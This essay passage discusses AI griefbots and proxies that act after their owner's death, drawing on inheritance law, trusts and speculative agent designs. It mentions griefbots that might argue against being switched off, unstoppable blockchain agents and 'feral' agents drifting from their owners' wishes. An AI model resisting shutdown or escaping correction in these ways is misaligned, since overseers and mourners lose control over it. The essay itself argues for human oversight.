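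Her refusal would mostly bind the proxy and the company behind it. Her grandson could still paste her letters into a general chatbot and ask it to speak as her. In a small test by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, but the companion app Replika agreed.

### The law in 2026

American law on the likenesses of the dead comes mainly from the states, and most of it protects commercial value. In California, heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years if these had commercial value when the person died. Since January 2025, heirs can also sue for at least $10,000 in damages over an unauthorised digital replica in a film or sound recording. There are exceptions for uses such as news and satire. New York protects likenesses for 40 years after death and tightened its rules on digital replicas in December 2025.

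These laws suit dead actors better than they suit Ana, whose likeness had no value to advertisers and whose grandson wouldn't be selling it. The act that may let her executor read her digital records doesn't cover imitating her, and her privacy rights ended when she died.

Van Kempen and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation generally doesn't cover the dead, and that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as resembling "existing persons", which seems to exclude the dead. The AI Act does require providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but a griefbot that no one consented to can still comply.

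China's Civil Code goes further for ordinary people. If someone harms a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, the dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue, whether or not any of these had commercial value. That would help the Crecentes. It would do little for someone whose children had made a griefbot of them against that person's wishes, because the right to sue would fall to those same children.

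The Pelkey ruling is narrower than any of these. It limits what an Arizona judge may rely on at sentencing and does not cover whether a family may make such a video and watch it at home.

### Labels, opinions and endings

Labeling griefbots as AI is the simplest proposal, and it is necessary but not enough. Pelkey's video was labeled and still swayed the judge, and the Colorado participants said "grandma" to a narrator that had just explained it wasn't her. Nearly everyone in these cases knew they were dealing with software, but they couldn't tell which parts came from the dead person.

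So labels would be more useful on individual statements. Ana's proxy could mark each statement as her own words, with the date and a link to the letter, or as a guess. If it had no source for a story about a windy day and a scarf, it wouldn't tell it. But people like griefbots largely because using them feels like conversation, and a label after every endearment would spoil that. A reasonable compromise is to leave small talk unlabeled and mark anything presented as a memory, a wish or an opinion.

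A stricter rule would forbid new opinions. Fredbot, for example, only quotes. King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI* describes somewhat similar existing services, which index a person's recorded stories so that relatives can search them. Under this rule, the proxy couldn't answer the grandson's question about his girlfriend, which might disappoint him, but it could show him what Ana wrote about his previous girlfriends.

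A complete ban on proxies speaking as the dead seems too strict for private conversations about small things. If someone asks a proxy whether its dead principal would have put more garlic in the soup, a wrong guess does little harm. A ban makes more sense in public, where a judge, voter or journalist may give an opinion more weight than it deserves because they hear it in a dead person's voice. Somebody living usually benefits, and that person can make the argument in their own name and quote the dead accurately.

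The other open problem is how a griefbot should end. Morris and Brubaker warn of a *second death*, when a mourner loses the person again because the company fails, the software becomes obsolete or the family can't pay the fees. Shutting down a griefbot deliberately could also hurt the mourner. The ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska propose procedures for retiring griefbots with dignity, perhaps through a digital funeral.

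A company that charges by the month has a reason to make leaving difficult, and a griefbot that begged its user to stay would be horribly effective at that. A griefbot should never argue about being switched off, and it shouldn't send messages that pull people back into a conversation they hadn't planned to have. Morris and Brubaker make a similar point about notifications, because mourners do better when they choose when to grieve and when to get on with other things.

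Ana could make the ending easier by setting a date for it in advance, such as a year after her death, with her grandson free to stop sooner. He should then keep her letters, photographs and recordings, since those are hers and losing them would be worse than losing the ghost. If he also wants the transcripts of his talks with the ghost, the proxy should store them separately under his name, so that his children don't read about the scarf and think their great-grandmother remembered it.

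## Proxies that keep acting after death

A griefbot mostly talks, but Ana's proxy also pays a charity, orders food and renews subscriptions. After her death, someone has to decide whether any of this should continue. Her executor could stop the proxy, let an heir take it over, or have it carry out a few instructions Ana left.

### Stopping it or passing it on

The proxy should stop by default when Ana dies, because most of its weekly tasks no longer have a point. The executor should copy its records and then ask the company to close the account. If Ana left little property, this doesn't require a full court process, because the New York statute accepts a sworn statement called a small-estate affidavit instead of proof of the executor's appointment.

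If Ana's grandson takes over the proxy, he becomes a new principal. He has to give his own permission and use his own card, because Ana's permission ended when she died. He also needs an empty preference model, or the proxy may turn down his invitations because Ana disliked parties. The company should keep a dated copy of Ana's records for the executor before he starts. Otherwise the proxy will mix his data with hers, and nobody will be able to separate them later.

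He should also be free to refuse. One of the unsolved problems Hu and Fangting list is an agent that no heir will accept. This is hard to solve for agents that nobody can switch off, but if nobody wants Ana's proxy, the company can delete it.

### What wills and trusts already do

People have long left instructions for after their deaths. In her will, Ana names who gets her property. Her executor pays her debts, hands out what is left and is then finished. A trust can last much longer. Its trustee holds property for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries, and can keep paying them for decades.

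Executors and trustees owe duties to living people who can take them to court, and they have to deal with situations that the will or trust document doesn't cover. If a proxy carried out Ana's instructions on its own, nobody would have those duties.

A trust also generally needs somebody who can enforce it. Albert Endacott left money to an English parish council for "some useful memorial to myself", and in 1959 the Court of Appeal held the trust invalid. English law allows trusts for charity and for only a few private purposes, such as looking after a grave or a pet. A trust whose only purpose was to keep Ana's proxy running would probably fail in England too, though some countries have passed laws that permit private-purpose trusts.

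### Why the law limits how long the dead may govern

The lumber baron Wellington Burt died in Michigan in 1919. He left his children and grandchildren small allowances and withheld most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, according to CBS News' *Millionaire's heirs get inheritance after 92 yrs*. Twelve descendants shared $100 million to $110 million in 2011. The youngest, who was 19, was born more than 70 years after Burt died.

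Burt's will used about as much time as the *rule against perpetuities* allowed. ABA Journal's *Perpetuities Rule Finally Ends $100M Waiting Game for Lumber Baron's Heirs* explains that a right to property under a will must become settled, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the will's author died. Minnesota didn't permit such a long trust, so several children and grandchildren received $5 million in Minnesota leases early, according to All About Estates' *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg*.

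One reason for the limit is that the dead can't respond to new facts. Burt couldn't learn that a descendant was ill or that a business needed money. Another is fairness between generations. If everyone could control their property forever, people born later would have little say over much of what they owned. Lawyers call this the problem of the *dead hand*.

The limit varies from place to place. England now sets it at 125 years for most new trusts, and some American states allow trusts that last for centuries or forever. The rule also concerns only when property rights become settled, so it wouldn't stop a proxy from sending letters in Ana's name for 200 years.

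Worth magazine reports that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, raised the dead-hand problem during a 2026 panel discussion of generative ghosts. The magazine extends the problem to a ghost with a will, a brokerage account and a set of instructions, which would be an economic actor. Meredith Ringel Morris suggested on the same panel that a ghost might earn money for its descendants by working as a computer science professor.

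### When a purpose no longer makes sense

Charities can keep money indefinitely, so they need another way to deal with outdated instructions. Courts use *cy-près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", to redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose is no longer workable.

In 1928, the banker Gaspard Farrer anonymously gave about £500,000 to create a "National Fund". The trustees were to let it grow until it could pay off Britain's whole national debt, alone or with other money. Parliament had to pass a special act to let it grow for so long.

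By 2021, the fund was worth about £600 million, but the debt was £2,277.6 billion, roughly 3,800 times as much. If the fund grew 3% relative to the debt every year, it would take about another 280 years to catch up.

In *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*, Zacaroli (2022) set out how an English judge decides what to do with such a fund. The judge considers the spirit of the original gift, which is the basic intention behind it and may be broader than its wording. The judge also considers whether the new purpose is close to the old one and whether it would be useful today.

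The two sides had the same letters from the 1920s but disagreed about what Farrer intended. The Attorney General thought Farrer wanted to reduce public debt and encourage others to do the same. The trustee thought he wanted to benefit the whole country, especially future generations, and to inspire generosity, so the money could go to charitable causes in general. Zacaroli (2023), a later judgment in the same case, records the decision to send the fund to the commissioners who manage the debt. Civil Society's *Appeal to redistribute National Fund's £600m to charities fails* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld that decision, finding that Farrer had never intended a permanent fund for general charity.

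The judge's approach resembles the earlier suggestion that Ana's trustee update the facts but keep her values. The case also shows why a proxy shouldn't redirect her money on its own. Both readings of Farrer's letters were reasonable, and the two sides could argue for them in public before someone with authority to choose. A proxy would probably pick one reading, and perhaps nobody would know there had been another.

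### A trustee trained on the dead person

Some estate lawyers would like software to answer such questions in the dead person's place. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever* (Murphy, 2025) describes an AI trustee trained on the emails, journals and hypothetical decisions of the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Joseph Pulitzer, for example, told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, but it began to lose money after he died. His trustees had to guess what he would have wanted, and Murphy imagines them being able to ask him.

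As with an incapacitated patient, the answer would only be a prediction. Murphy's most cautious version treats it that way, as a "living letter of wishes" that advises a human trustee.

Software can't be a trustee in most American states, because a trustee has to be a person or a certain kind of organisation. As a workaround, Murphy suggests making a company the trustee and requiring its human manager to follow the software's directions. The manager is supposed to catch the software's errors, but can do little about them without the right to disobey.

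Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that software should handle only operational work, such as keeping accounts and calculating what each beneficiary is owed. The first reason is that AI lacks judgment. A trustee selling a house should usually get the best price but may turn down a higher bid if the bidder is in financial trouble, and Brown thinks software would accept the highest bid. A good language model of 2026 would very likely spot the problem if it had the bidder's accounts. The second reason, accountability, is stronger because it will still hold if models improve. A trustee who makes a careless decision may have to repay the loss, but software has no legal personality and no money.

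### The Afterlife Delegation Protocol

Two works from August 2026 describe hypothetical agents that outlive the people who set them up. Both are speculative design, the practice of making a realistic object from a possible future to study it, and neither is a deployed system. In both, the agents run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so an agent can hold its own money and no single company can shut it down.

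Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, propose an "agentic will" with three stages:

1. While alive, a person talks to an AI interviewer about what their agent may say, spend and refuse to do, and what may end it. They can revise the will and test it in a simulation, for instance by having a grieving relative approach the agent.
2. When somebody reports that the person has died, the system weighs evidence from registries, chosen witnesses and the person's silence. It leaves time for challenges, and any authenticated sign of life from the person overrules everything else.
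3. Once the finding of death is final, nobody can change the will. The agent takes control of the money and begins to act.

The first stage exists as a website where people can draft and rehearse their wills. Hu and Long never activate the wills or build agents of anyone who has died.

The design keeps the signed will separate from the agent's growing memory and from its AI model, which the agent can replace with a newer one. This separation would help ordinary proxies too, because it keeps something the software inferred last year from being mistaken for something Ana signed. The agent spends only the income from its money. If that income falls, the agent cuts back in steps, from full operation to memorial tasks, then to preserving its archive, and finally to dormancy.

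Hu and Long are recruiting people of different beliefs and have reported four early observations. One participant, whose faith Hu and Long don't mention, wanted the agent to keep retouching their photographs forever so that they wouldn't look worse dead than alive.

Participants from Chinese traditions of ancestor veneration welcomed a lasting agent as an extension of what families already do. One wanted it to bless the grandchildren every year at Qingming, the festival for tending graves. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency, as families now burn paper money, and it would spend the money on its running costs.

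Buddhism teaches that people should let go, which conflicts with having an agent that never stops. Some participants reconciled the two by having the agent give to others and recite scripture, so that the merit would benefit the person's next life.

Christian participants wanted the agent to speak about them but never as them, because they believed the soul had gone elsewhere. They were comfortable with the agent doing charitable work indefinitely. One asked whether an agent that kept repaying people after the participant's death could make up for things the participant regretted, and so change what was waiting for them.

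These observations come from a few individuals, so they don't show what members of any faith generally want. Hu and Long also haven't yet reported any from Hindu, Muslim or atheist participants. Still, the observations suggest that a single default would suit people badly, since one person's act of devotion could offend another person's beliefs.

### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

Hu and Fangting wrote their *Agent Inheritance Protocol* as a fictional technical standard dated February 2035. It discusses whether to terminate an agent when its owner dies, set it free, or pass it on. Termination is impossible on a system built to have no off switch, and freeing the agent leaves nobody responsible for what it does. The standard therefore requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent in time, a community votes on a new owner, and if too few people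 vote, the agent becomes common property.

Hu and Fangting tested the rules by pitting designers against attackers, and found that someone could technically follow the rules while defeating their purpose.

Their account of proxy drift is more useful for thinking about Ana. Once the principal is no longer there to correct the agent, its model still gets replaced, its memory still fills up, and its environment still rewards some behaviour over others. An agent that has to pay for its own computing will eventually do whatever earns the money, regardless of what its owner wanted. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, like domestic animals that have gone wild.

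A proxy is much more likely to misbehave when nobody corrects its errors. Suppose a lasting error enters the proxy's behaviour in 1% of months, and Ana usually notices and fixes it within two months. The proxy then misbehaves about 2% of the time. If nobody is checking, the chance that it is still free of such errors after ten years is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

Ana's proxy would probably drift less than an agent that has to trade to keep running, because a company runs it for a fee. But the company may update the model or change its commercial deals, and Ana won't be there to notice if the proxy then starts donating through a more expensive service.

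### What exists today

Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024, is the closest real example. Its agents run on language models, hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and post on social media. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent issues a token for people to trade and uses the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with slightly altered settings.

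The experiment produced five generations of agents. By May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had bought the new agents' tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to step in repeatedly to protect later generations. These agents fell far short of reliably carrying out somebody's wishes for a century.

Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, had identical code, but within two weeks Adam had rejected human help in designing their offspring, while Eve had welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories of social media. That is plausible, but language models' outputs also vary at random, so one pair is weak evidence. Neither agent was departing from an instruction, because nobody had given them one on the subject. A clearer warning comes from trolls who repeated an insult until it entered an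 agent's memory and the agent began to use it. A dead person's agent with a public account could be vulnerable in the same way.

Calling such agents unstoppable is an exaggeration, at least for now. The developers of Spore.fun kept a kill switch, and the social network X could suspend the agents' accounts. (Botao Amber Hu is an author of all three of these works, so they aren't independent assessments of how likely ownerless agents are.)

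### Does removing the executor protect the will?

Hu and Long point out that every older way of acting after death depends on trusting living people, while the agent they imagine would depend on nobody. This has some appeal, because executors can be lazy, greedy or sure that they know better. Max Brod published the manuscripts Kafka had asked him to burn, and an agent that nobody could override would have burned them.

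Hu and Long also give the main reply, that "trust was the safety valve". Trustees and courts adapt old instructions when circumstances change, and they can stop those that have begun to harm people. If an unstoppable agent had managed Farrer's fund, it might still be holding the money until the fund matched the debt.

The case for removing the executor is also wrong to assume that this removes discretion. Hu and Long's agent has to interpret its obligations before it acts. If Ana's will told it to "support adults who want to learn", it would have to decide whether that included a cookery course, and a newer model might answer differently from an older one even though the text hadn't changed. The discretion would pass from an executor Ana chose to the companies that train the models.

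Human discretion protects people only if someone can hold the human responsible. A trustee whom nobody can sue isn't much of an improvement on software. In the United States, state law can weaken this protection. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that Tennessee no longer requires trustees to act in good faith, and that South Dakota, Delaware and New Hampshire let a trust's terms remove trustees' duties entirely.

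So Ana should keep a human in charge who has real duties and is free to refuse. Her proxy can still protect her from a bad executor. It could send each beneficiary a copy of her instructions and report any payment that didn't go out, so the executor couldn't ignore those instructions unnoticed.

### An instruction for Ana's proxy

Suppose Ana wants her gift to the reading charity to continue for a while after she dies, and has written her grandson two birthday letters for the proxy to send. She can't rely on the proxy's existing permission, because even a durable power of attorney ends at death. Instead, her will can put money in a small trust and name her friend Ruth as trustee, and Ruth can use the proxy as a tool. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains that American trustees may delegate work to an agent if they take reasonable care. But it is doubtful that software counts as an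 agent, so Ruth should make the decisions herself.

Ana could begin with the permitted acts:

> Once my executor has confirmed my death, the proxy may send $200 a month to the reading charity and send my grandson the two birthday letters I have written, without changing them. It may do nothing else.

While Ana was alive, the proxy could ask her about anything her instructions didn't cover. Now it does nothing in those cases. It can't reply to her friends or write a third letter, because Ana would have no chance to correct it. If she turns out to be alive, the proxy stops everything at once, as in Hu and Long's design.

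Next comes the spending limit:

> The proxy may spend $200 a month on the gift and $20 a month on its own fees, up to $5,280 in total.

This covers exactly two years. Ruth should put the money in a separate account, so the bank will refuse any further payment even if the proxy malfunctions. Paying for the gift and fees forever would cost far more. If the trust spent only its income and earned 4% a year, it would need $2,640 / 0.04 = $66,000, which would otherwise go to Ana's heirs.

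Ana also has to say what her overseer can do:

> Every three months, the proxy must ask Ruth whether to continue, and it may send nothing more until she says yes. Ruth may stop it at any time, but she may not give it new tasks. If Ruth can't serve, my executor will choose someone else.

Ruth would have to answer seven times in two years. If she died the day after saying yes, at most three gifts would go out before the proxy stopped. The proxy can safely stop here if she doesn't answer, since a late gift does little harm. If Ana wanted someone else to decide where the money went, she could use a *directed trust*, in which a third party guides the trustee. O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* discusses the 2017 model law for such trusts.

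The expiry date should be firm:

> All of this ends two years after my death, and nobody may extend it. The company must then cancel the proxy's access to my accounts and give my letters and photographs to my grandson.

If Ruth or the grandson thinks the charity deserves more, they can give their own money. With a short term, the gift is also more likely to still make sense. Under the earlier illustrative numbers, the chance that all the facts behind it still hold is 74% after two years and 22% after ten.

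Finally, Ana needs to say what should happen if a clause no longer fits:

> I give this money to help adults learn to read. If the charity stops teaching them, or the proxy isn't sure whether it has, the proxy must hold the payment, tell Ruth why, and send her this instruction. Ruth may choose another charity that teaches adults to read. If a letter no longer suits my grandson's life, Ruth may hold it back and tell him it exists. Any money left at the end goes to the town library.

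This lets Ruth do on a small scale what the judge did with Farrer's fund, without going to court. The gift continues if the charity only changes its name, but Ruth can pick another reading scheme if it starts campaigning for a longer school day. Because of the library clause, nobody in the family gains by deciding that Ana's wishes have become impossible to carry out.

The letters may be harder to judge. One might congratulate the grandson on his marriage after he has divorced. The proxy could easily rewrite it, but then the grandson would receive a letter that Ana never wrote. Ruth can ask him whether he wants the original.

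Ana should also make sure that the plan works without the proxy, because the company could raise its prices or close. Ruth needs her own copies of the instruction and the letters so that she can set up the monthly payment at the bank and post the letters herself.
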